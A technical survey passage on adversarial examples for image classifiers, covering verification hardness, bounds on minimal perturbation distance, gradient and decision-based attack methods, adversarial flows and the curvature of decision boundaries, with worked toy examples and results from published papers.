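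Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the aim is to set each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every clause is true. A single ReLU can compute a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if any variable is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c in place of c. It then adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true. A method that could always decide quickly whether the network can produce that total would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

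*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found gaps in this proof. For example, inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and the original construction did not properly rule out solutions that match no true-or-false answer. The paper repaired the proof and showed that the problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes manageable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of on-off settings to try.

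A later paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), proves that even an approximate answer can be hard to find. For l1 distances in a network with n neurons, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of n (about 9 for 10,000 neurons), unless all NP problems have fast solutions. Restricting the number of inputs doesn't help enough either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. Their result implies, under standard assumptions, that any exact algorithm's running time must grow as a power of the network's size, and that this power increases with the number of inputs.

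Soltanalian tested mathematically whether only networks with contrived weights are hard to verify, by adding random noise to every weight and constant in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that the worst cases remain hard after the noise.

These results concern worst cases, and exact methods do work on some useful networks. Katz and colleagues' solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search, and it proved for certain inputs that small perturbations would not change the collision-avoidance system's advice. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) represents each ReLU's setting with a 0-or-1 variable and solves the problem with a general-purpose optimiser. This method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST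 classifier and perturbations of at most 0.1 in the l-infinity norm, it found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the digits and proved that none existed for the rest.

### Upper and lower bounds

When the minimal distance can't be computed exactly, researchers can still bound it from both sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the nearest boundary point can't be further away than the adversarial example it found. A failed attack gives no bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label, so it gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at 0.05 and a certificate rules out label changes up to 0.02, the minimal distance is between 0.02 and 0.05. For the same reason, attacks tend to overestimate a model's robust accuracy and certificates tend to underestimate it.

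The linear formula leads to a simple certificate. If the margin can't fall by more than L per unit of distance, a picture with margin M is at least M/L from the boundary. For a linear classifier, the smallest such L is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound is exact. For a deep network, the smallest L over the whole input space is hard to compute, and Froese and colleagues show that with three or more layers it is hard even to approximate. An overestimate of L still gives a valid certificate, but for a shorter distance.

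In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how much the changes found by attacks exceed the smallest change that produces a given wrong label. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for the Reluplex solver. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they started with a lower bound of zero on the smallest change and an upper bound from an attack. They then narrowed the bounds by bisection, using the solver to check whether an adversarial example existed within the midpoint distance, until they were less than 0.001 apart.

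In the l-infinity norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. In these, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true smallest distance averaged 0.038. The finished cases were probably not typical, because the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063. In many individual cases, the true distance was 30 or 40 per cent shorter than the attack's. The attack had started downhill in the wrong direction, like the search in the one-value example above. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much, but first taking a small step towards the true solution did.

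They also tested an adversarially trained version of the network. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions, the average true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, the increase shows that the training did more than make the gradients harder to follow, at least for these few digits and this small network. An increase in the attack's distances alone would not have shown this.

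For larger networks, researchers usually run several attacks and keep the shortest distance found for each picture. This is still an upper bound on the true minimum, and Croce and Hein found that some attacks drastically overestimate it.

### Horenko's minimal adversarial path

The terms "minimal adversarial path" and "minimal adversarial distance" come from Horenko's *On existence, uniqueness and scalability of adversarial robustness measures for AI classifiers* (2023). Later versions of the paper, which appeared in a journal in August 2025, replace "path" with "perturbation".

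Horenko's problem differs from the minimum-norm problem in two ways. First, the change must lower the probability of the current label by at least a chosen amount δ, which here is a number and not a perturbation. The label may stay the same: with two classes, a drop from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves it unchanged, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes it. Second, some features may have to stay fixed. In medical data, a patient's weight can change but their age can't. Holding features fixed can never shorten the distance. In the linear example with weights 3 and 4, the l2 distance was 4 when both values could move. If only the second can move, the distance is 20/4 = 5, and if only the first can move, it is 20/3, or about 6.7.

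The main theorem applies to eSPA, Horenko's cell-based classifier. eSPA places K centres in the feature space and assigns each input to the nearest one, after weighting the features by importance. The inputs assigned to one centre form a Voronoi cell. Label probabilities are constant within a cell, so an input must move to another cell to lower the probability of its current label.

Each cell is convex, because flat walls halfway between pairs of centres enclose it. A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given input, and standard methods find it efficiently. Horenko therefore solves one convex problem for each of the other K − 1 cells, excluding those that can't be reached without changing a fixed feature, and keeps the shortest distance. Computing time grows linearly with K and polynomially with the number of features. A solution exists if at least one suitable cell is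 reachable, and it is unique unless two cells tie for the shortest distance.

The theorem as printed compares all reachable cells without checking that the probability in each is low enough. Suppose a person's cell has a 95 per cent probability of an insurance claim, a cell 1 unit away has 80 per cent and a cell 2 units away has 3 per cent. If the probability must fall by at least 90 percentage points, the correct choice is the cell 2 units away, but the printed procedure would choose the nearer one. Discarding cells where the probability is too high before comparing distances fixes this and adds almost no computation.

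A ReLU network also divides its input space into convex regions, so the same strategy would work in principle. But an eSPA user chooses the number of regions, K, and can keep it small, while in a ReLU network that number can grow exponentially. Horenko's guarantee of a minimal distance therefore depends on the classifier being simple and doesn't carry over to large image networks.

Horenko applied the method to a public dataset of health-insurance claims. The changeable features were smoking, body-mass index and average daily steps. The classifier separated claimants from non-claimants with an AUC of 0.98, meaning it ranked a random claimant above a random non-claimant 98 per cent of the time. With a required drop of 0.9, Horenko concluded that about three-quarters of the claimants could have avoided their claims by changing these three features. In a similar analysis of heart-failure patients,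 with a required drop of 0.5, the figure was about one-third of those who died.

These figures describe how the classifier responds to edited records, not what would happen if people changed their habits. If an illness causes someone both to walk less and to make a claim, adding steps to the record would lower the predicted risk without treating the illness. Testing the advice would take a trial, or at least an analysis designed to separate causes from correlations, and Horenko reports neither. Which intervention is "smallest" can also depend on how the features are scaled, because the distance combines steps per day with points of body-mass index. Smoking status is a yes-or-no feature, but the convex problems treat it as a continuous number, so the solution may include a value between yes and no.

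## How gradients trace a path to the boundary

A large image network has too many linear regions to check them all, so researchers usually look for short adversarial paths by following gradients. A gradient describes the model only near the current image, so the main methods correct for this in different ways. Some take many small steps, some repeatedly solve a linear approximation, some adjust the permitted distance as they go, and some approach the boundary from the far side.

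A toy model with two input values, x and y, shows how gradients trace a path to the boundary. Suppose x and y can take any value, and the margin of the current class is M = x² + 4y² − 1. The decision boundary is the ellipse x² + 4y² = 1, and every point inside it has a different label. The gradient of the margin is (2x, 8y). At the original input, (2, 1), the margin is 7 and the gradient is (4, 8).

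Under a norm budget, the straight line from the original input to the search's endpoint can also serve as the adversarial path, so the path need not follow the route the search took.

### Signed-gradient steps

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss ℓ:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

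The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0. This gives the best step for a linear classifier, but when the boundary is curved, the step can go too far. In the toy model, the loss rises as the margin falls, so the attack lowers both coordinates by ε, and the new margin is 5ε² − 12ε + 7. This is negative only when ε is between 1 and 1.4, so a budget of 1.2 changes the label, but a budget of 1.5 carries the point through the ellipse to (0.5, −0.5), where it has its original label again. Larger budgets don't always help on real networks either. On some datasets in the *DeepFool* experiments, the one-step attack could not change every label even with a very large budget.

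The iterated version takes smaller steps of size τ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + τ · sign(∇ℓ(xₖ)))

Here, if a value has moved more than ε from its original, clipping moves it back to that limit. With ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.1, ten steps take the toy input diagonally from (2, 1) to (1, 0), which is on the boundary. The gradient's second entry is zero there, so later steps lower only the first value, and clipping stops the search at (0.5, 0). The margin at that point is −0.75, so the iterated attack succeeds with the same ε at which the single step failed.

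In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) distinguish two forms of the iterated attack. The basic iterative method starts at the original picture, while projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, starts at a random point nearby. Researchers often treat the two as the same method.

Taking signs is the right choice only for the l-infinity norm. Weigand and colleagues give a general rule for a step of size τ in the lp norm. If g is the gradient of the loss and 1/p + 1/q = 1, each input value changes by

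τ · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

For p = 2, this is an ordinary gradient step rescaled to length τ. For p = 1, the limit of the rule changes only the value with the largest gradient entry, or shares the step equally among tied values. At the start of the toy search, the three norms give different directions:

| Norm | Step of size 1 | Initial fall in margin per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
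| l-infinity | (−1, −1) | 12 |
| l2 | (−0.45, −0.89) | 8.9 |
| l1 | (0, −1) | 8 |

### DeepFool

With signed steps, someone has to choose τ. DeepFool calculates each step from the model instead. It pretends that the margin is linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation by the shortest route, and repeats the calculation there. For two classes and the l2 norm, the step is the formula for a linear classifier with the local gradient g in place of the weights:

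r = −(M / ‖g‖₂²) · g

On the toy model, the method behaves as follows:

| Step | Point | Margin | Length of next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1.65, 0.30) | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| 2 | (1.24, 0.00) | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 3 | (1.02, 0.00) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The steps shrink quickly near the boundary because this is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function is zero. But the point never crosses the ellipse, because the toy margin curves upwards. The margin is therefore at least as high as its linear approximation, and every step stops slightly short. A search on a real network often ends on the boundary in the same way, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across. In the toy model, this moves the endpoint from (1, 0) to (0.98, −0.02), just inside the ellipse and 1.44 from the start.

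With more than two classes, the method steps towards the nearest approximate boundary. It chooses again at every step, so the rival class it moves towards can change during the search. The algorithm as published needs the gradient of every class score at each step, which on ImageNet means 1,000 gradients. For other norms, the method uses the matching version of the linear formula. The l-infinity version moves every value by the same amount, as signed-gradient steps do, but still calculates the size of each step.

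The paper describes the algorithm as greedy and does not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. The algorithm can miss the smallest one because each step takes the shortest way from the current point to an approximate boundary, without using the original input. The line from the original input to the nearest boundary point must meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving the endpoint along the boundary would shorten it. In the toy model, the line from (2, 1) to DeepFool's endpoint at (1, 0) meets the ellipse at 45 degrees. That endpoint is 1.41 from the start, while the nearest boundary point, at about (0.93, 0.18), is 1.35 away.

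### Attacks that adjust the radius

An attack can keep the original input in the calculation by limiting the perturbation to a radius around that input and adjusting the radius during the search. The radius shrinks when the perturbation succeeds in changing the label and grows when it fails. Within the radius, gradient steps move the input toward the point where the margin is lowest.

In the toy model, a circle of radius 1.4 around (2, 1) passes through the ellipse, so a search at that radius can change the label. A circle of radius 1.3 lies outside the ellipse, so every search at that radius fails. A search that keeps adjusting the radius crosses the boundary repeatedly, overshooting less each time, and with suitable steps it settles near the true distance of 1.35. The gradient steps turn the perturbation until it is perpendicular to the boundary, which DeepFool's steps don't do.

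DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, applies this idea in the l2 norm. It uses the gradient to adjust the perturbation's direction and changes the length separately, shortening it slightly after a success and lengthening it slightly after a failure. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends the approach to the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. It also keeps track of the smallest successful perturbation so far and uses its size to guide the radius.

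Scionis and colleagues built a more recent attack of this kind, APGDmin, from Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD). APGD works at a fixed budget, while APGDmin searches for the minimal distance in a single run for each picture:

1. It sets the first radius to the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient, the estimate that a linear classifier would give. In the toy model this is 0.78 in the l2 norm, the length of DeepFool's first step.
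2. It takes a gradient step and projects the result back to within the radius.
3. If the label has changed, it moves the radius towards the size of the best perturbation found so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius.
4. It scales the step size in proportion to the new radius, so that a small radius gets small steps.
5. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

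The changes to the radius shrink over the run, following the falling part of a cosine curve. Large changes early on help the attack find the right range of distances, and small changes at the end let it settle. In the l1 norm, the attack keeps APGD's l1 step, which changes only some of the pixel values, and an exact projection onto the valid images within the radius.

### Moving along the boundary

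The methods described so far start at the original picture and need gradients, which an attacker can't compute without access to the network's internals. Many commercial services return only a label. Decision-based attacks need only labels. They start with a picture that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else or random noise, and try to bring it as close to the original as possible without losing the new label.

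Boundary Attack moves a misclassified picture along the boundary towards the original by trial and error. It proposes a random sideways move combined with a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the picture is still misclassified. HopSkipJump, as Morimoto and colleagues describe it, replaces most of the guesswork with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It tests the labels of many pictures that differ slightly from a point on the boundary, then averages the differences, adding those that keep the new label and subtracting those that lose it. The result is roughly the perpendicular direction. The attack steps that way, further into the new class, and then uses bisection to return to the boundary along the line to the original.

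Suppose the toy search starts inside the ellipse at (0, 0). Bisection along the line to (2, 1) finds the first boundary point. Each later round takes a step of 0.3 perpendicular to the boundary and bisects again. With the exact perpendicular direction instead of an estimate, the first rounds give:

| Round | Boundary point | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0.35) | 1.446 |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.26) | 1.366 |
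| 2 | (0.91, 0.21) | 1.348 |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.19) | 1.346 |

The search slows as it approaches the nearest point, where the outward and return moves lie on the same line and cancel out. On a real network, the moves can also cancel out at a point that is only locally the nearest. Estimating the perpendicular direction takes many label requests, and the estimate is noisy.

Where an attack stops affects what a defender can do. Many gradient attacks leave the picture only just across the boundary, so a second attack may push it back into its original class. Morimoto and colleagues use this to recover correct labels by attacking a suspect picture until its label changes and taking the new label as the answer. This is harder when a black-box attack stops well beyond the boundary, or when a targeted attack has moved the picture into a class to which the model originally gave a low probability.

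### Adversarial flows

As the step size of an iterated attack shrinks, its zigzag path looks more and more like a smooth curve. In a 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2026, Weigand and colleagues worked out which curve this is and when the attack converges to it.

They define an energy E(x) as the negative of the loss, so that raising the loss lowers the energy. For a smooth energy, an infinity-curve of maximal slope is a curve u(t) that meets two conditions at almost every time t:

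|u′(t)| ≤ 1

d/dt E(u(t)) ≤ −|∂E|(u(t))

The first condition limits the curve's speed to 1 in the chosen norm. In the second, |∂E| is the slope, the fastest rate at which the energy can fall per unit of distance from a given point. It equals the dual norm of the gradient. At a speed of 1 or less, no curve can lower the energy faster than the slope, so the two conditions together require the curve to lower the energy as fast as the speed limit allows.

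The word "infinity" refers to an exponent in a family of such curves, not to the l-infinity norm. An exponent of 2 gives ordinary gradient flow, whose speed equals the size of the gradient. In one dimension, with energy x²/2 and a start at x = 1, gradient flow follows e^(−t), slowing down as the slope flattens and never reaching the minimum at zero. The infinity-curve follows 1 − t, keeping a constant speed until it stops at the minimum at time 1.

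The same curve satisfies a differential inclusion. A differential equation gives one velocity at each point, while an inclusion gives a set of permitted velocities:

u′(t) ∈ the velocities v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 that maximise −∇E(u(t)) · v

When speed is limited to 1 in the l-infinity norm, using the signs of the loss gradient as the velocity raises the loss at the maximum rate. If an entry of the gradient is zero, any velocity between −1 and 1 works equally well for that input value, so the steepest path is not unique. For example, the curves (−t, 0) and (−t, −t) both lower the energy E(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at the maximum rate.

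Euler's method approximates such a curve by repeatedly choosing a permitted velocity and following it for a time τ. An iterated signed-gradient attack does exactly this before clipping takes effect, and the fast gradient sign method is a single Euler step of size ε.

To prove that the curves exist, Weigand and colleagues use a different approximation, the minimising-movement scheme. From each point xₖ, it moves to a point with the lowest energy within distance τ:

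xₖ₊₁ ∈ argmin { E(x) : ‖x − xₖ‖ ≤ τ }

For a network, each step requires solving a small but still difficult optimisation problem. Replacing the energy with its linear approximation around xₖ gives the problem an explicit solution, the signed-gradient step. The approximation error disappears as τ goes to zero, so the scheme's convergence can carry over to the attack.

The convergence result assumes that the loss is a continuously differentiable function of the input and that its gradient doesn't change too abruptly (it is Lipschitz continuous). Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or GELU can satisfy this, but ReLU networks generally don't, because their gradients jump when a ReLU switches on or off. Under these assumptions, Weigand and colleagues prove two versions:

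- In any lp norm with p from 1 to infinity, the attack converges over a total time ε. At a speed of at most 1, it can't leave the budget in that time, so clipping has no effect.
- In the l-infinity norm, it converges over any length of time, even when clipping keeps the picture at the edge of the budget.

The second version depends on l-infinity budgets being boxes. Stepping and then clipping gives the best point in the overlap of the two boxes for the linear approximation. With l2 budgets, which are round, stepping and then projecting can miss the best point in the overlap.

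Both versions guarantee convergence only along a subsequence. For total time T, the proof uses step sizes T/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shows that some subsequence of them leads to an infinity-curve. Another subsequence might lead to a different curve. If the curve is unique, the whole sequence converges to it, but the example with energy x₁ shows that uniqueness can fail in the l-infinity norm even for a linear model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the limiting curve reaches the decision boundary, since the curve can stop at a local maximum of the loss.

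Weigand and colleagues extend the analysis from single pictures to whole datasets. They keep the labels fixed and define how far a dataset has moved as the distance moved by the picture that moved furthest. Under this measure, moving the dataset as steeply as possible means moving almost every picture along its own infinity-curve.

### Steepest and shortest routes

A curve that follows the steepest slope all the way may still not end at the nearest boundary point. In the toy model with the l2 norm, gradient flow is given by x′ = −2x and y′ = −8y. In relative terms, y shrinks four times as fast as x, so the route from (2, 1) is the curve y = x⁴/16. It meets the ellipse at about (0.993, 0.061), 1.38 from the start. The infinity-curve takes the same route at constant speed.

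| Route | Endpoint | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the nearest point in l2 | (0.933, 0.179) | 1.346 | 1.067 |
| Gradient flow | (0.993, 0.061) | 1.377 | 1.007 |
| DeepFool, before the extra 2 per cent | (1, 0) | 1.414 | 1 |
| Signed-gradient steps | (1, 0) | 1.414 | 1 |

Gradient flow misses the nearest point because it follows the slope at its current position. At the start, changing the second value lowers the margin twice as fast as changing the first, so the path mostly changes the second value. Close to the ellipse, further changes to the second value have little effect, but the path has already moved far in that direction. The shortest route changes the first value more and the second less.

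The curve is about 1.43 long, longer than the straight line between its ends. The difference matters if a search stops after travelling a distance equal to the budget, as in the first version of the convergence theorem. With a budget of 1.4, the search would stop just short of the ellipse, even though the curve's endpoint and the nearest boundary point are both within 1.4 of the start.

Here, signed-gradient steps find the nearest boundary point in the l-infinity norm, their own norm. No boundary point is less than 1 away from (2, 1) in that norm. The steps succeed because neither entry of the gradient changes sign on the way. As long as the signs stay the same throughout the box that the budget allows, the lowest margin is always at the same corner, and the diagonal path leads straight to it. In a deep network, the signs can change from one step to the next.

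The gap of about 2 per cent between gradient flow and the nearest point comes from the curvature of this one margin function, so it isn't an estimate for real networks. The gap can be much larger if the path heads for the wrong part of the boundary.

### When the search fails

A search can also fail because the gradient is too small to use. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin M multiplied by −1/(1 + e^M). At the toy model's starting margin of 7, the size of this factor is about 0.0009. Multiplying both class scores by 20 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it raises the margin to 140 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁶¹. Networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which can't represent a positive number that small, so the gradient becomes exactly zero. Taking signs or rescaling the step makes up for a small gradient only if it isn't zero.

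The negative of the margin avoids this problem, because its gradient has no such factor. For models with at least three classes, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the loss unchanged. Scionis and colleagues run APGDmin with both cross-entropy and DLR, since one version may succeed on a picture where the other fails.

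Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, compared PGD with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed partly to expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are uninformative. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 0.5, an ordinarily trained network still classified 14.76 per cent of the test pictures correctly under PGD, but only 0.20 per cent under AutoAttack. Almost all its apparent robustness was therefore due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Their best adversarially trained model scored 58.11 per cent under PGD and 57.71 per cent under AutoAttack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take this agreement as proof that uninformative gradients don't explain the model's robustness. It is good evidence, but both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

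Step size causes other failures. A signed step moves each value with a nonzero gradient entry by the full τ, even when the search is close to its goal, so the picture can keep jumping back and forth across the best point. With very small steps, the search avoids this but may run out of time before it reaches the boundary. Halving the step at checkpoints, as APGDmin does, allows large moves early and fine adjustments later.

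Local optima are harder to deal with, because the gradient doesn't show whether a better solution exists elsewhere. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built an example with two input values and a loss that has two hills, one 200 high at (6, 2) and one 500 high at (−6, −2). Their attack maximizes the loss minus 3 times the squared distance from the start, so it trades damage against distance instead of looking for the nearest boundary point. They ran one search from (−1, 1) and another from (1, −1), each for 8,000 small steps. The first climbed the lower hill and stopped at (2.17, 1.98), while the second climbed the higher hill and stopped at (−3.96, −2.00). The first search ended with a loss minus distance penalty of about 126, but would have reached about 415 if it had gone to the second search's endpoint.

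Their remedy is to share endpoints across a batch of pictures. After a round of gradient steps, each picture moves to whichever endpoint in the batch gives it the highest total, and the gradient steps resume from there. They prove that the probability of a nearly optimal result approaches 1 as the batch grows. The method may still be impractical for large images, because covering a space with thousands of dimensions could take an enormous batch.

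Attacks on a single picture more often use random restarts, which repeat the search from different points within the budget and keep the smallest successful perturbation. They can also use targeted runs, each steered towards a different wrong class. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 12,000 queries per picture among such options, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. At each stage, the algorithm chose the option that brought the results closest to the best known distances for the fewest extra queries, averaged over 17 models. It could choose up to five restarts of most attacks, and targeted runs at the nine most likely wrong classes.

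| Norm | Queries for first runs | Queries for restarts | Queries for targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| l1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| l2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| l-infinity | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

In every norm, more than 70 per cent of the queries went to repeated searches. Carlini, Katz and colleagues had found that random starting steps helped little on their small MNIST network. The models in the newer experiment were much larger, and almost all had been trained to resist attacks, so single searches may have missed short perturbations more often. The best kind of repetition also depends on the norm. Targeted runs received the largest share of queries in l0 and l2 but almost none in l1 and l-infinity, where new starting points were more effective for the same number of queries.

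## The shape of the decision boundary near real inputs

A gradient search follows the slope at its current point, so the shape of the boundary around the input determines how close the search comes to the nearest label change. The shape also determines how much longer a path becomes when its initial direction is slightly wrong.

### Normal direction and curvature

At any smooth point of the boundary, the gradient of the margin points along the normal, the direction that leads straight across the boundary. The tangent directions are at right angles to the normal and run along the boundary. The shortest adversarial path in the l2 norm follows the normal. If the boundary is flat, a straight path at an angle θ to the normal is 1/cos θ times as long, so a path at 60 degrees is twice as long.

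A random direction is almost at a right angle to the boundary's normal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, a picture with d values has to move about √d times the shortest distance along a random line before its label changes. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √d is about 388. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the distance is about √(d/m) times the shortest, so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions can still change the label at about ten times the shortest distance. Their experiments on deep networks agreed closely with these estimates.

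Curvature measures how fast the boundary bends away from its tangent directions. A plane that contains the normal and one tangent direction cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best. If F is the difference between two class scores and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature in a tangent direction v is

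κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

For the elliptical boundary x² + 4y² = 1 from the earlier toy model, the curvature has size 8/2 = 4 at the sharp end, (1, 0), where the best-fitting circle has a radius of 1/4. At (0, 0.5), where the ellipse is flatter, the size is 2/4 = 0.5.

The sign of the curvature indicates which way the boundary bends. Suppose an image is a distance r from a spherical boundary of radius 4r. If the wrong class fills the sphere, the boundary bulges towards the image, and a straight path more than 53 degrees from the normal misses it. If the image is inside the sphere, the boundary curls around the image, and even a path at a right angle to the normal reaches the boundary after about 2.6r. The shortest path has length r in both cases, but the boundary is much easier to miss in the first.

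The loss can curve too, and this affects the length of the shortest path itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature of the loss. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest l2 distance is

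(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

Otherwise, this is a lower bound. With g = c = 1, the formula gives:

| Curvature ν | Shortest distance |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.2 |

The distance shrinks because the slope gets steeper along the way. If the loss varies in only one direction, it can curve sharply like this while the boundary stays flat.

### Curvature near photographs

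Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured boundary curvature for two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there, which are the curvatures along perpendicular tangent directions, starting with the most curved. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

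The decision boundary curved in the same directions near many images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the directions in which it curved most near 100 training images, extracted the ones these images had in common, and found that the boundary also curved strongly in these directions near images they had not used. The leading directions looked like small, localised stripe patterns. The researchers then measured what fraction of the l2 length of various changes lay within the 200 main shared directions.

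| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for random noise matches chance, since the square root of 200/3,072 is about 0.26. Adversarial perturbations lay in the curved directions far more than chance predicts, and differences between images lay in them far less. Noise restricted to the 200 directions also changed many more labels than noise of the same size outside them.

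Near natural images, the negative curvatures outweighed the positive ones. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, shows what the sign means in its detection algorithm. The algorithm subtracts the score of the image's own class from the other class's score, so negative curvature means that a sideways step from the boundary tends to fall back into the image's own class. On average, the wrong class bulges towards the natural image, like the ellipse in the toy model. Seen from an adversarial image just across the boundary, the same surface has positive average curvature, because the natural image's class wraps around the bulge.

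This gives a way to detect adversarial images without training on any. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 94 to 97 per cent of natural images and 93 to 96 per cent of perturbed ones. (The printed table labels the signs the opposite way from the text, but the sign separates the two groups either way.) On ImageNet, the method detected very small perturbations of GoogLeNet's inputs with over 95 per cent accuracy and recovered the original label in 92 per cent of cases. Its accuracy fell for larger perturbations, as expected for a method that uses only the local shape of the boundary.

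### Persistence and crossing angles

The boundary's shape can also be studied with noise. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an input and count how many noisy copies keep its label. The input's 0.7-persistence is the largest σ for which at least 70 per cent of the copies keep the label at every smaller σ.

If the boundary were flat, persistence would contain the same information as distance. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary could change the label, so an input at distance r on either side would have a 0.7-persistence of about 1.9r, whatever the number of dimensions. Along a straight line across the boundary, persistence would fall steadily to zero and then rise at the same rate.

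Bell and colleagues found a different pattern on a line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped abruptly around the boundary. They take this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, so that noise easily changes the adversarial label but rarely the natural one. This agrees with the asymmetry in the curvature measurements.

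For VGG-16, 0.7-persistence averaged 0.0146 for goldfinch photographs and 0.0011 for adversarial images made from them. For the older AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. These averages are weaker evidence of curvature than the abrupt drop, because an attack that stops just past a flat boundary would also produce images with low persistence. Adding noise to an adversarial image often moved it into a third class instead of back to its original one, so the original class may not be the only one surrounding the adversarial region.

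In some small MNIST networks, adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a single-layer network heavily regularised to keep its weights small, adversarial images had an average persistence of 12.2, compared with 1.9 for natural digits. This network was only 87 per cent accurate, and attacks had to change its inputs so much that the resulting images were very stable in their new class. In the largest convolutional network, adversarial images were less persistent, as usual, at 0.09 compared with 0.79 for natural digits.

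Bell and colleagues measured the angle at which lines cross the boundary. They located each crossing by bisection, found thousands of other boundary points close to it, and estimated the normal from the direction in which these points varied least. Lines between two test images tended to cross obliquely, while lines from test images to adversarial ones were closer to perpendicular but still tilted. Only the shortest l2 path has to cross at a right angle, so the remaining tilt may simply mean that the attacks did not find the shortest path.

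### How much boundary there is

Distance and curvature describe the boundary near one point. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much boundary a region contains. They call this amount the boundary's volume, which is the counterpart of surface area in a space of thousands of dimensions. The inputs within a small distance ε of the boundary form a thin layer whose volume is about 2ε times the boundary's. To estimate the layer's volume, they sampled 100,000 points in a region and counted how many a one-step attack could move across the boundary within ε. The attack can miss label changes, so the count tends to be too low.

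Researchers varied the rate of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off hidden neurons, in small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In the convolutional networks, boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Boundary volume in the areas between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, showed no such consistent pattern.

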